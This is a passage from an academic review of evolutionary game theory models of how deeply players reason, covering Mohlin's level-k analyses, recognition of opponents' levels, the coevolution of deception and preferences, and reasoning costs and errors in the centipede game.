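Mohlin's 2009 draft introduces a class of games in which players benefit from outwitting their opponent, and illustrates it with an experiment on chimpanzees that Menzel described in 1974. Belle, a low-ranking chimpanzee, had seen where the experimenters hid some food, and Rock, a dominant one, took it from her whenever she uncovered it. She began to sit on the food until he left, so he learned to push her aside and search there. She then sat further away and waited for him to look elsewhere, and he sometimes wandered off, then turned around suddenly just as she was about to uncover it.

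In what Mohlin calls "Machiavellian games", actions can be ordered from naive to cunning. The best reply to any action is a somewhat more cunning one, up to the most cunning action, and a player's payoff falls as her action gets further from that best reply. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, lower claims are more cunning.

Suppose that the travellers can claim any whole number from 0 to 9, and that the bonus and penalty are 1.75. Against a random opponent, raising a claim from c to c + 1 changes the expected payoff by (5.5 − c)/10, so the best claim is 6. Levels 1, 2 and 3 therefore claim 6, 5 and 4. The game between levels is:

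| | Against level 0 | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 (random) | 2.85 | 4.425 | 3.675 | 2.825 |
| Level 1 (claims 6) | 3.375 | 6 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| Level 2 (claims 5) | 3.325 | 6.75 | 5 | 2.25 |
| Level 3 (claims 4) | 3.175 | 5.75 | 5.75 | 4 |

Level 3 earns more than level 0 against every opponent, so level 0 dies out. Level 1 dies out next, because an equal mix of levels 2 and 3 earns more than level 1 does against each remaining level (6.25 against level 1, 5.375 against level 2 and 3.125 against level 3). Once only levels 2 and 3 are left, level 3 earns more against both. The replicator equation removes every strategy that repeated elimination of dominated strategies would remove, so the whole population converges to level 3.

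Level 3's share can shrink before it grows, though. Suppose that 98% of people start at level 1, and 1% at each of levels 2 and 3. Level 2 earns about 6.7 and level 1 about 5.9, but level 3 earns only about 5.7 because it undercuts by more than it needs to. Level 2 therefore spreads first. Level 3 begins to earn more than level 2 only when level 1 has fallen to roughly 43% of the population, and level 3 then takes over.

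Everyone earns less as deeper reasoning spreads. The bonus and the penalty cancel out between the two travellers, so the average payoff equals the average of the lower claim in each pair. It is 6 when everyone is at level 1, 5 at level 2, and 4 at level 3. If deeper levels are present too, the average keeps falling until level 7, which claims 0. Levels 8 and above also claim 0, so such a population ends up with some mixture of levels from 7 upwards, all earning nothing.

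The argument for other games in this class is similar once level 0 has disappeared. The best reply to level 1 is level 2's action, and the best reply to any deeper level is at least as cunning. Level 2 is therefore always closer to the best reply than level 1. After level 1 disappears, level 2 disappears for the same reason, and so on up to the highest level or the equilibrium.

### When level 0 survives

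Level 0 dies out in two of these three games and survives in hawk-dove. To see why, suppose first that only levels 0 and 1 exist, and let s be level 1's action. Define

A = u(random, s) − u(s, s) and B = u(s, random) − u(random, random).

B is how much more level 1 earns than level 0 against level 0. It is positive because s is the best reply to level 0's random play. A is how much more level 0 earns than level 1 against level 1. If A is negative, as it is in the stag hunt (−1.5) and the traveller's dilemma (−1.575), level 0 always earns less than level 1 and dies out. If A is positive, the population settles with a share A/(A + B) at level 0. In hawk-dove, A is 0.5 and B is 0.25, so the share is two thirds.

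Level 0 can then survive even in a game that repeated elimination solves completely. Mohlin gives an example:

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Play B | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Play C | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Choosing B a quarter of the time and C otherwise earns more on average than choosing A, whatever the opponent does. Once A is eliminated, C is better than B, so both players should choose C. Level-0 players choose at random, and level-1 players choose B because it earns 8 against the third of level-0 players who choose A. But two level-1 players earn nothing against each other, and a population of levels 0 and 1 settles at 15/19, or 79%, level 0.

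This result no longer holds once level 2, which replies to B with C, is added. In the resting population of levels 0 and 1, both levels earn about 2.1, and a level-2 player earns about 2.5. Level 2 does better than level 0 against all three levels, so level 0 disappears. The 2009 draft acknowledges that this is the one result that doesn't carry over to the level-k model, but reports that the mixture remains stable in the cognitive hierarchy version. That conclusion rests on an arithmetic error. The draft says that level 2 plays B as long as level 0 outnumbers level 1 by more than three to one, but the correct ratio is nine to one. The ratio in the resting population is under four to one, so a level-2 player there chooses C, as in the level-k model.

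The same problem affects any stable mixture of levels 0 and 1 in the cognitive hierarchy model. Both levels earn the same, and level 0 earns the average over all actions, so unless every action earns that amount, at least one earns more. A level-2 player knows the relative shares of levels 0 and 1. If level-2 players are rare, she therefore knows what nearly the whole population is doing and will choose an action that earns more than the average. In the level-k model, she replies to level 1 alone and might miss such an action.

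Level 0 survives when the population settles where all actions have the same payoff, as in hawk-dove. It is vulnerable when the game includes a clearly bad action. Mohlin shows this by adding a third action to hawk-dove that is worse than the other two against any opponent. Level 0 chooses it a third of the time. The average of the payoffs to levels 1 and 2 is then always higher than level 0's payoff, so level 0 dies out. In the level-k version, the familiar mix remains, with a third of the population at even levels and two thirds at odd ones. If the top level is 2, two thirds of people are level 1 and one third are level 2. Laboratory estimates are fairly similar.

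Level 0 survives in the 11–20 game for a different reason. It asks for 20 shekels, a guaranteed income that the other levels have to beat. With levels 0 to 3, each level earns 20 on average when the shares are 5%, 10%, 15% and 70%, and a population that starts close to this mixture returns to it. If level 4 were added, it would earn 30 on average by undercutting the large group at level 3.

### Players who know the equilibrium

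Mohlin adds a "Nash type", which always plays an equilibrium strategy, to test why such a type doesn't replace all these levels. The other levels ignore it when they form their beliefs. If a game has several equilibria, the Nash type plays a symmetric, evolutionarily stable one, and in coordination games it picks the one whose action does best against a random opponent.

In the stag hunt, the Nash type therefore hunts hare like everyone above level 0 and gains nothing on them. In hawk-dove, it plays hawk a third of the time and earns 4/3 − 2h. The average payoff in the population is 1 − 3h², so the Nash type's advantage is

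3(h − 1/3)².

The Nash type's share grows whenever the population is away from the equilibrium and stops growing once the population gets there. Suppose that levels 0, 1 and 2 and the Nash type each start with a quarter of the population. Their final shares are about 22%, 38%, 13% and 27%, so the Nash type gains less than two percentage points. Level 1 gains the most because there were too many hawks at the start.

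In the traveller's dilemma, the Nash type claims 0, and whether it can spread depends on the other players' highest level of reasoning. If everyone is at level 3, they earn 4 from each other, while a Nash player gets only the bonus of 1.75, so she can't invade. If everyone is a Nash player, they earn nothing, but a level-3 player loses 1.75, so she can't invade either. Both populations are stable, and in a mix of the two, the Nash type takes over only if it starts with more than 56% of the population. When level 5 is the highest, its players claim 2, and the Nash type needs just over 12.5%. Level-6 players claim 1 and earn less from each other than a Nash player earns from them, so the Nash type can spread from any starting share. Mohlin thinks the cases with a low top level matter most, because a mutation that produces Nash players probably wouldn't appear until fairly sophisticated players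 were already common.

The Nash type knows the theory of the game but nothing about the population. Mohlin's other addition, the "rational expectations" type, replaces the highest level. It knows the true shares of all the levels and what they will do, and it plays a best reply to the whole population, including its own type.

This type is much more damaging to the others because it always plays a best reply to the population's current behaviour. It therefore earns at least the average payoff, and strictly more unless the whole population is already playing a best reply to itself. Mohlin proves that if all types are present at the start, the population's behaviour then approaches a Nash equilibrium in any game. Any level that keeps using an action outside that equilibrium dies out.

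In the traveller's dilemma, an informed player who enters a population of level-3 players claims 3 and earns 4.75, while the others earn 4. As informed players become more common, they have to undercut one another as well as the level-3 players, so their claims fall. Level 3 never recovers, because the highest claim in a population is never a best reply. Eventually everyone is informed, claims 0 and earns nothing.

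The simpler levels do better in hawk-dove. Suppose that 20% of people are level 0, 40% are level 1, 20% are level 2 and 20% are informed. Hawks from the first three groups make up 30% of the population. If one in six of the informed players also plays hawk, the total is exactly one third, and everyone earns 2/3. The informed players thus bring the population to equilibrium immediately, and because all groups earn the same, selection does not change their shares.

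Mohlin doubts that evolution would produce such an informed type. The type must find behaviour that is consistent with its own belief about that behaviour, which is a different kind of problem from computing one more best reply. Evolution usually works in small steps, so the informed type would probably have to develop from a deep level of reasoning, and the gains from reaching that level might never justify the effort.

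### A life of many games

In Mohlin's model, two people who meet play a randomly chosen game, so a level's overall payoff is the average of its payoffs in each game, weighted by how often that game comes up. Mohlin analyses one game at a time and infers from these extreme cases what would happen with a mixture of games. Mohlin concludes in the draft that a mixture may plausibly lead to a population where several levels coexist and most people are at relatively low ones.

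Levels can easily coexist. Suppose that a share w of all meetings are traveller's dilemmas with the payoffs above, that the rest are hawk-dove, and that levels 0 to 3 are present. Level 0 dies out for any positive w, because an equal mix of levels 2 and 3 matches it in hawk-dove and beats it in the traveller's dilemma. Level 1 also dies out, because it plays dove as level 3 does but earns less than level 3 in the traveller's dilemma unless nearly nine tenths of the population are at level 1. Hawk-dove prevents level 1 from reaching that share, because level 2 does well against so many doves.

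Levels 2 and 3 are left. In hawk-dove, level 2 earns 1 − 3x₂ more than level 3, and in the traveller's dilemma it earns 1.75 − x₂ less. Weighting the two by their frequency and setting the total to zero gives

x₂ = (1 − 2.75w) / (3 − 4w).

| Share of meetings that are traveller's dilemmas | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28% | 72% |
| 20% | 20% | 80% |
| 30% | 10% | 90% |
| 36.4% or more | 0% | 100% |

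Whether level 3 takes over depends as much on the size of the payoffs as on how often each game is played. If the hawk-dove payoffs were twice as large, traveller's dilemmas would have to make up more than about 53% of all meetings for level 3 to take over. Adding some stag hunts changes only the speed, because levels 2 and 3 earn the same in them.

It is harder to explain why the survivors should be *low* levels. Suppose that w is 20% and level 4 is also present. Level 4 plays hawk, as level 2 does, but claims 3 instead of 5. Against a population that is mostly level 3, this earns far more, so level 4 replaces level 2, and the population settles at 57% level 3 and 43% level 4. If there is a level 5, it replaces level 3 in the same way, and so on until claims reach 0. So even a small share of traveller's dilemma games moves the surviving pair up to the two deepest levels available. Together,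 the two kinds of game explain why people differ, but not why most stop after one or two steps. Explaining that requires something that holds the deeper levels back, such as costs of reasoning, which Mohlin leaves out of the formal analysis, or opponents who can recognise a player's level.

Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014), in *Theory of Mind*, found that the mixture of games limited depth in their simulations. Their players meet the same opponent repeatedly and learn from the opponent's choices. The simplest type estimates how often the opponent takes each action and usually chooses a best reply, which makes it level 1 in a hierarchy that starts from past play. Each deeper type assumes that the opponent is one of the shallower types and tries to work out which one, and how it learns. Devaine and colleagues number the five types 0 to 4, which correspond to levels 1 to 5 here.

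The two games were hide and seek, in which one player wins whatever the other loses, and a coordination game in which a couple chooses between ballet and football. Devaine and colleagues had every pair of types play each game repeatedly, simulated each pairing 500 times, and fed the average payoffs into the replicator equation.

When all the games were hide and seek, the types died out in order, from the shallowest up, and level 5 took over. In this game, a player almost always does better than a shallower opponent, although her gains shrink as the gap between their levels widens. A very deep player has more possible opponents to tell apart, so she predicts each one less accurately.

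When all the games were coordination games, level 1 disappeared quickly, and the population slowly settled at a mixture of levels 2 and 3. Two players at level 1, or two at level 2, coordinate badly because they adjust in the same way and keep missing each other. Players at different levels coordinate well. Level-2 players with deeper partners earn the highest payoffs, and nobody gains by going beyond level 3.

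Most mixtures of the two games gave one result or the other. Below a certain share of coordination games, the deepest type dominated, and above it most of the population was at levels 2 and 3. The threshold was lower when pairs played each other for longer, so with enough time to learn, even a fairly competitive environment would limit depth of reasoning. The opposite happens in the mixture of hawk-dove and traveller's dilemmas. The difference comes from the coordination game, since all levels above 0 earn the same in a one-off stag hunt, whereas a shallower player can earn more than a deeper one in these repeated games.

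Nash players didn't survive in any of the mixtures Devaine and colleagues tried. No other type did better than Nash players on average, but the other types earned more when they met one another. Players who repeated whatever had worked in the past survived only when the games were very short.

Devaine and colleagues compare the types that survive in their simulations, which they call levels 1 and 2, with the levels most common in the laboratory. But their simplest type already takes one step of reasoning by the experimenters' numbering, so the simulated population is about one step deeper than the real one. They also point out that their levels are ways of learning about an opponent, while the laboratory levels describe choices in games that people play once.

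## What changes when players recognise each other's level

A player gains nothing from being shallow if nobody can tell how deeply an opponent thinks. If opponents can tell, they will adapt to her, sometimes in a way that helps her. In hawk-dove, an animal that always fights gets the whole resource from any opponent that recognises it, because the best reply to a hawk is dove. Such a gain from being unable to adapt is a commitment advantage, an idea that goes back to Thomas Schelling's 1960 work.

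Güth and Yaari applied the idea to the evolution of preferences in 1992, and Banerjee and Weibull showed in 1995 that limited rationality can bring a similar advantage. In Banerjee and Weibull's model, as Mohlin describes it, some players always take the same action, like Stahl's dumb players, while others optimise. In one version the optimisers know what each opponent will do, and in the other they know only how common each action is.

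Hawk-dove shows the difference. Suppose the optimisers recognise fixed hawks and doves, and two optimisers who meet play the mixed equilibrium. The payoffs are then:

| | Against a fixed hawk | Against a fixed dove | Against an optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed hawk | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fixed dove | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Optimiser | 0 | 2 | 2/3 |

The fixed doves die out, because optimisers do as well as doves against hawks and better against everyone else. The fixed hawks survive, because a lone hawk among optimisers earns 2 while the others earn 2/3. Hawks spread until they make up 40% of the population, and everyone then earns 0.4.

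If the optimisers can't recognise individuals, a third of all actions end up being hawk and everyone earns 2/3. Fixed hawks may survive in this case too, but they have no advantage over an optimiser who happens to play hawk.

### Travellers who recognise levels

Mohlin's 2009 draft applies this to levels. When two players of different levels meet, the higher-level player detects the other's level and plays the best reply to what that player will do. The lower-level player detects nothing and plays as usual. Two players of the same level recognise each other and play an equilibrium.

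Take the traveller's dilemma with claims from 0 to 9 and a bonus of 1.75. A level-1 player who meets anyone deeper claims 6, and the deeper player claims 5. A level-2 player who meets level 3 claims 5, and her opponent claims 4. Equals both claim 0. With levels 1 to 3, the row player earns:

| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 0 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Level 2 | 6.75 | 0 | 2.25 |
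| Level 3 | 6.75 | 5.75 | 0 |

When players could not recognise each other's level, level 3 took over this population. When they can, level-3 players earn nothing from each other, while a level-1 newcomer earns 3.25 from each of them. They know that she will claim 6, so they undercut her by only one. She earns less than her opponent in each of these meetings, but far more than a level-3 player earns against another.

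The three levels each earn 2.62 on average when about 19% of people are level 1, 23% are level 2 and 58% are level 3. This mixture is stable. For example, if level 1 falls to 10% and the other two keep their relative shares, level 1 earns 2.93 and the others 2.13, so level 1 recovers.

The same holds for every other disturbance. Let v₁, v₂ and v₃ be the changes in the three shares, which add up to zero. Multiplying each level's change in share by its resulting change in payoff and adding up gives

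−(6v₁² + 4v₂² + 4v₃²),

which is always negative. The levels that have become more common therefore earn less, on balance, than those that have become rarer. Under the replicator equation, this brings the population back to the mixture from any starting point at which all three levels are present.

Adding a level 4 does not drive out the lower levels either. The shares of levels 1 to 4 become roughly 17%, 15%, 14% and 54%, and the average payoff is 2.69. This result explains why shallow thinkers persist, but more than half of the population is still at the deepest level, whereas most people in experiments are at level 1 or 2.

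Mohlin presents the result as a way for cooperation to evolve, since players earn more than the 0 they would get in equilibrium. But they earn less than the 4 that a population of level-3 players gets when nobody can recognise anyone else's level, so recognition lowers payoffs in this example.

### Level 0 and other complications

Level 0 does not die out in this example, contrary to the draft's claim about games like this one. Everyone above level 0 would recognise a player who claims at random and would claim 6 against her, so she would earn about 4.43 on average, well above 2.62. A level-0 player has the strongest commitment of any level, because nothing an opponent does can change how she plays.

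The error is in the proof, which compares level 0 with an equal mix of the other levels. It puts the mix's average payoff at or above the highest claim plus the bonus. That sum is 10.75 in this game, but no player can earn more than 9.75. The mix earns 4.5 against level 1, 3 against level 2 and 1.83 against level 3. Level 0 earns 4.43 against each of these levels, so it does better than the mix against levels 2 and 3.

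If real level-0 players are present from the start, they grow to about 77% of the population. The other levels share the rest in the same proportions as before, and everyone earns 3.2. The mixture of levels 1 to 3 is therefore stable only if level-0 players exist in other players' beliefs but not in the population. Many laboratory estimates support that assumption, but the study of team messages does not.

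Mohlin concedes that having players of the same level play the equilibrium against each other might look arbitrary, and tries two alternatives. In one, each player thinks her equal has not recognised her level. She therefore expects her opponent to play as usual and undercuts by one, so two level-1 players both claim 5, two level-2 players claim 4 and two level-3 players claim 3. Level 2 then dies out, and the population settles at 12.5% level 1 and 87.5% level 3, with fewer low-level players than when equals play the equilibrium.

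Recognition also changes how the more sophisticated types fare. When levels were hidden, the Nash type, which always claims 0, could take over if it was common enough. Now every opponent above level 0 recognises it and claims 0 in reply, so it earns nothing from them and disappears. The informed type, which drove out all the others when levels were hidden, now makes no difference because it behaves as the deepest level already does, best-responding to shallower opponents and playing an equilibrium against its equals.

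Hawk-dove needs more care than the draft gives it. Mohlin concludes that all levels above 0 end up equally common, but reaches this by simplifying the payoffs so that a hawk and a dove who meet both earn 0. That simplification leaves every best reply unchanged. But it removes the reward for making an opponent back down, which matters once opponents respond to a player's level. With the original payoffs, the table is:

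| | Against level 1 | Against level 2 | Against level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Level 2 | 2 | 2/3 | 2 |
| Level 3 | 2 | 0 | 2/3 |

When players recognise each other's level, level 2 takes over the population. Level-2 players expect their opponent to play dove, so they play hawk, and deeper players know this and play dove. Adding levels above 3 changes nothing, because they also play dove against level 2. Only level 0 can invade, because all other levels play dove against a random opponent. The population would then settle at 77% level 0 and 23% level 2.

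### Can people recognise a level?

These results depend on who can recognise whose level, and the economist Larry Samuelson has warned against making such assumptions without a good reason. Mohlin takes the warning seriously, because a modeller who is free to choose what players observe could explain the survival of almost any departure from rational self-interest. But Mohlin argues that the assumption follows from what a level is. A level reflects a player's theory of mind, or understanding of how other people think, and someone with a better theory of mind should be able to detect a worse one.

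This is a fair defence of the half of the model in which deeper players recognise shallower ones. It doesn't explain why players of equal depth should recognise each other and then play the equilibrium, and that assumption produces the zeros in the traveller's dilemma table.

The laboratory evidence is mixed. In Georganas and colleagues' experiment, people adjusted their play to their opponents' quiz scores only in the undercutting games, and their levels in those games did not carry over to the guessing games, so watching someone play one kind of game may reveal little about how she will play another.

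A more serious problem is that high-level players would gain by pretending to be low-level. Suppose that a level-3 traveller enters the stable mixture and behaves normally against levels 1 and 2, but passes as level 1 when she meets another level-3 player. She claims 6, her opponent claims 5, and she earns 3.25 instead of 0. Her average payoff is about 4.5, against 2.62 for everyone else. The definition of a level doesn't rule this out, and a good theory of mind should provide the skill needed to do it.

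### Recognition as a matter of chance

A weaker assumption is that players recognise an opponent's level only some of the time. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) studies this case in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two cooperators earn A each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns A + 1 while the other player gets 0. The game ends at a random time, and a player's type is how far ahead she foresees the end. A one-step player learns that the game is ending only when the last round arrives, while a three-step player learns it when three rounds remain. Each player observes the other's type with probability p, independently of whether the other observes hers.

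Foresight is different from a level, but knowing an opponent's foresight creates a similar temptation. A player who knows when her opponent will start defecting does best to start one round earlier, much as a player in the traveller's dilemma does best to undercut the other's claim by one.

In the stable outcome Heller describes, the population contains only one-step and three-step players. They all cooperate until the last few rounds. One-step players defect only in the last round. Three-step players defect in the last two, or in the last three if they recognise the opponent as another three-step player.

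With A = 5 and p = 50%, the average earnings over the last three rounds are:

| | Against one-step | Against three-step |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 11 | 6 |
| Three-step | 12 | 5 |

Each type does better against the other than the other does against itself, as in the hawk-dove game, so the two can coexist. Here each makes up half of the population.

The general formula comes from two differences. By defecting in the second-to-last round, a three-step player earns one point more than a one-step player would, whoever the opponent is. But when she meets another three-step player, either may recognise the other and defect a round earlier still, which costs each of them p(A − 1) on average. If foresight of three steps has a cost c, the two types earn the same when the share of three-step players is

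(1 − c) / (p(A − 1)).

Players who look two steps ahead do worse than both. A three-step player who recognises a two-step player starts defecting three rounds from the end, as she would against another three-step player, and the two-step player doesn't expect it.

The outcome is stable only for intermediate chances of recognition, namely when

A(1 − c)/(A − 1)² < p < (A − 1)/A,

provided that c is below 1/A and the game is likely to last long enough. With A = 5 and no cost, p has to lie between about 31% and 80%.

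If p is below this range, one-step players are recognised too rarely to benefit much, and the two types would be in balance only if more than 80% of the population were three-step players. A three-step player who didn't know her opponent's type would then assume she was probably facing another three-step player, and would defect a round earlier.

Players with more foresight set the upper limit. Suppose one of them recognises a three-step opponent. If she defects four rounds from the end, she gains one point immediately but loses A in the next round if the opponent would otherwise still have cooperated, which happens with probability 1 − p. When p is above 80%, the gain is larger than the expected loss, and players begin to defect earlier and earlier.

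A population that always defects is also stable, but only against very small groups of newcomers. If each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, a group just over 0.25% the size of the population can invade if its members cooperate after any round in which both players did the same thing. If A is above 3 and foresight takes little enough effort, the mixture of one-step and three-step players is the only stable outcome in which players cooperate early on.

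This matches people's behaviour fairly well. Heller cites an experiment by Selten and Stoecker in which people played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. They usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four.

### When players can deceive

Heller's main model still takes the chance of recognition as given, although an appendix lets players influence it. Robson and Samuelson objected in 2011 that the signals by which people reveal themselves also evolve, and that we "cannot simply assume that mimicry is impossible". Heller and Mohlin respond in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences* (2019) by letting the ability to deceive evolve.

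Each player in their model inherits a cognitive level and a set of preferences, which need not match the payoffs that determine how many offspring she has. Higher levels reduce fitness more. When players of different levels meet, the higher one may deceive the other, with a probability that depends on both levels. Players at the same level never deceive each other. A successful deceiver knows her victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do. Without deception, both players see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium of the game defined by those preferences.

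Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, everyone in a stable population is at the lowest level and plays efficiently, meaning that the two players' payoffs add up to the highest possible total. In the traveller's dilemma, the efficient outcome is for both to claim 9.

Suppose the players at the highest level claim 5 when they meet each other. New players could enter at the same level who are indifferent between all their own claims, so they can claim 9 among themselves and behave exactly as the existing players do against everyone else. They earn 9 instead of 5 from each other and as much as the existing players in every other meeting, so they spread. Arthur Robson introduced this argument, now known as the "secret handshake", in 1990.

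A similar argument applies to any other type in games without ties between payoffs. Each type must play efficiently with itself, or newcomers who do so could replace it. Different types must then also play efficiently with each other. Otherwise people would earn more from their own type than from others, and any type that became slightly more common would meet itself more often, earn more and keep growing, so the mixture would fall apart. In Mohlin's traveller's dilemma, by contrast, a mixture of levels is stable because players of the same level earn the least from each other.

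Efficient play also has to be stable against deceivers. If everyone claims 9, a player who secretly claims 8 gets 9.75, a gain of 0.75. Suppose that a higher level lowers a player's payoff by 0.3 but lets her deceive half of the people she meets. She earns 9 + 0.375 − 0.3, or about 9.08, on average, so deceivers can invade. If the higher level lowers her payoff by 0.5 instead, she earns about 8.88, so deceivers can't invade.

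Heller and Mohlin divide the cost of each higher level by its probability of deceiving someone at the lowest level, and call the smallest of these ratios the effective cost of deception. An efficient outcome is stable if the gain from deviating is no larger than this cost and the game includes an action, such as claiming 0, that holds the opponent below the efficient payoff. Both players hunting stag is always stable because neither gains by deviating. If the gain is larger than the cost, games without ties have no stable population.

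Different levels can coexist in games with ties, such as rock-paper-scissors. In these games, higher-level players beat lower-level ones, but their extra ability reduces their payoff by exactly as much as they win.

Deception disappears in this model even though its players are much better at it than real people are. But this result relies on players of the same level seeing each other's preferences perfectly. Heller and Mohlin (2015), in an earlier draft of *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, find that if they can't, any outcome in which each player's action is the only best reply to the other's can be stable, however inefficient it is. Examples are both travellers claiming 0 and everybody in a population hunting hare.

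## How reasoning errors and costs limit depth

In the traveller's dilemma, selection favours ever deeper reasoning, yet most people in experiments stop after one or two steps. Depth might be limited by the energy needed to maintain a more capable brain, which is used whether or not the extra reasoning helps. Errors might also limit depth, because each step of level-k reasoning starts from the conclusion of the step before, so an early mistake affects every later step.

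### What a small cost does

Stahl showed that levels beyond some point die out if the cost of depth eventually exceeds the highest payoff in the game. In some games, much smaller costs are enough. Suppose reasoning at level k costs kc. In the stag hunt, all levels from 1 upwards hunt hare and earn 3 before costs. Level 2 then earns c less than level 1, so its share shrinks relative to level 1's however small c is. If c is below a half, everyone ends up at level 1.

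A small reasoning cost also changes the result in hawk-dove. Without costs, level 0 earns exactly the average of levels 1 and 2, and many mixtures can persist. With a cost of c per level, level 0 earns 1.5c more than that average. Level 2 dies out, and for c below a quarter the population settles with a share of 2/3 + 4c/3 at level 0 and the rest at level 1. If level 0 exists only in other players' beliefs, levels 1 and 2 both survive, with (1 − c)/3 of the population at level 2. Levels 3 and above disappear because they behave like levels 1 and 2 but have higher costs. This is close to what experimenters find.

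Costs limit depth less easily in the traveller's dilemma. With claims from 0 to 9 and a bonus of 1.75, a player who undercuts everyone else by one earns 0.75 more than they do. Level k + 1 can therefore invade a population of level-k players unless each level costs more than 0.75. A small cost removes a higher level only if that level has no advantage over the one below.

It is also hard to say how large such costs are. Devaine and colleagues object that explanations based on brain size are not specific enough, because nobody knows how brain size relates to a particular mental ability. When players keep facing new games, as in Robalino and Robson's model, a small cost isn't enough to eliminate the more sophisticated players.

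### The centipede game

Two linked models of reasoning errors use the centipede game, which Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to end the game by taking most of a growing pot. In the six-step version from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiments, the pot starts at 0.5 and doubles with every pass, and whoever takes gets 80% of it. If nobody takes, the pot doubles once more and the first mover gets 80%.

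| | Take at 1 | Take at 2 | Take at 3 | Take at 4 | Take at 5 | Take at 6 | Nobody takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover gets | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 6.4 | 3.2 | 25.6 |
| Second mover gets | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 12.8 | 6.4 |

The standard solution uses backward induction, which starts at the last step and works backwards. At step 6 the second mover gets 12.8 by taking and 6.4 by passing, so she takes. The first mover expects this, so at step 5 he takes and gets 6.4 rather than passing and getting 3.2. The same argument applies at every earlier step, so the first mover should take immediately. The players then get 0.4 and 0.1, although both would get far more if they passed at every step.

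Real players seldom do this. A review by Krockow, Colman and Pulford found that most games end between one third and two thirds of the way through. Except at step 6, a player who takes now gets twice what she would get if the opponent took at the next step, but only a quarter of what she could get two steps later. Passing is therefore better whenever the probability that the opponent will pass is above one in seven.

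To apply level-k reasoning, the two models need a starting point. The one described second below uses a player who aims for the largest payoff available in her role and ignores what the opponent might do. As first mover she always passes, and as second mover she takes at step 6. Higher levels then behave as follows, if they make no mistakes:

| Level | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
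| First mover takes at | never | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Second mover takes at | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |

By the usual count, a level-1 player replies to a random opponent, and would also pass as first mover and take at step 6 as second mover. The levels in this table are therefore one lower. *Bridging Level-K to Nash Equilibrium* (2022) points out that a level-1 first mover keeps passing however long the game is, and that only quite high levels take early. Taking at once requires level 6 in a six-step game and level 100 in a 100-step game, by the usual count.

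### Errors that build on errors

In *Evolution of a theory of mind*, Lenaerts, Saponara and colleagues (2024) let players with different depths of reasoning compete in the four-step version of the game. Each player has a belief t, the step from which she assumes people will take, and a depth k. There are five possible beliefs, the last being that people always pass, and five depths from 0 to 4, which makes 25 strategies. A player with depth 0 takes at her first opportunity from step t. A deeper player assumes that her opponent shares her belief and reasons one step less.

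Suppose Alice has t = 3 and k = 2. She imagines that Bob expects her to take at step 3. Bob would then take at step 2, so Alice takes at step 1. Lenaerts and colleagues add a probability ε that a round of reasoning ends one step too early or too late, with both errors equally likely. The next round starts from the wrong conclusion and may add another error.

Errors spread with each round of reasoning. If ε is 0.19, a player who starts from step 5 and always aims to take one step earlier than her opponent reaches step 4 after one round with a probability of 81%, and steps 3 and 5 with 9.5% each. After a second round, she reaches the correct step, 3, 67% of the time, either because both rounds were right or because two errors cancelled out. She ends up at steps 2 and 4 about 15% of the time each, and at steps 1 and 5 about 1% each.

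Strategies spread by imitation in a population of 500. One person at a time compares her average payoff with that of another randomly chosen person, and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f_Y − f_X))),

where f_X is her own payoff, f_Y is the other's, and β is the strength of selection. When β is 0, she tosses a coin. When β is 0.31, she copies someone who earns one point more 58% of the time.

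Occasionally someone adopts a strategy at random. This happens so rarely that the new strategy either takes over the population or disappears before the next one arrives. A new strategy that always earned 0.1 more than the existing one would take over about 3% of the time at β = 0.31, compared with 0.2% for one with no advantage. The population thus moves between states in which everyone uses the same strategy. The share of time it spends in each state, called the "stationary distribution", is the model's prediction of how common each strategy is.

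Lenaerts and colleagues set β to about 0.31 and ε to about 0.19, the values for which the predicted endings best matched McKelvey and Palfrey's data. At those values, depth 2 was the most common and depths above 3 were the rarest. In the six-step game, they were rare or absent, although players could have depths up to 6. More noise favoured shallower reasoning. Lenaerts and colleagues also found that a cost that rose steadily with depth changed the overall pattern of beliefs only when it was excessive.

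The surviving players were also optimists, in that they took earlier than they had initially assumed others would. Under strong selection, one strategy could resist all the others. Players using it start from the belief that others always pass, reason three steps from there, and usually take about halfway through the game. Against immediate taking, this strategy always lost when ε was 0.06 or less. Above 0.06, either could win, depending on how common each was at the start, and above 0.12 the optimists won from most starting mixes.

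This result depends on how players are assumed to reason. In the version that fitted the data best, a player moves one step ahead of her imagined opponent only if this raises her payoff, and otherwise keeps her earlier conclusion. Lenaerts and colleagues also tried a rule without this inertia and one in which she always moves one step ahead. With either rule, depths 0 and 1 explained the data best, and strong selection led to immediate taking. They chose the rule partly for its fit to the data, so the match with human behaviour is weaker evidence for the model than it seems.

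### Late taking without any reasoning

Evolution can also produce late taking when nobody reasons at all. In Rand and Nowak's *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations* (2012), players inherit the steps at which they take. Immediate taking is fragile in the six-step game because passers earn far more against each other than takers do. Averaged over both roles, two immediate takers earn 0.25 each, and a person who always passes earns 0.15 against an immediate taker. But two people who always pass earn 16 each. Passers therefore do better than takers once they make up about 0.65% of the population, so two passers are enough in a population of 100.

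In a finite population, a second passer can easily appear by chance if selection is weak. *The Evolution of Cooperation in the Centipede Game with Finite Populations* (Smead, 2008) shows that finite-population models can explain partial cooperation in a way that the standard infinite-population models can't. Rand and Nowak later reproduced people's behaviour in two experiments by fitting only one number, the population size multiplied by the strength of selection.

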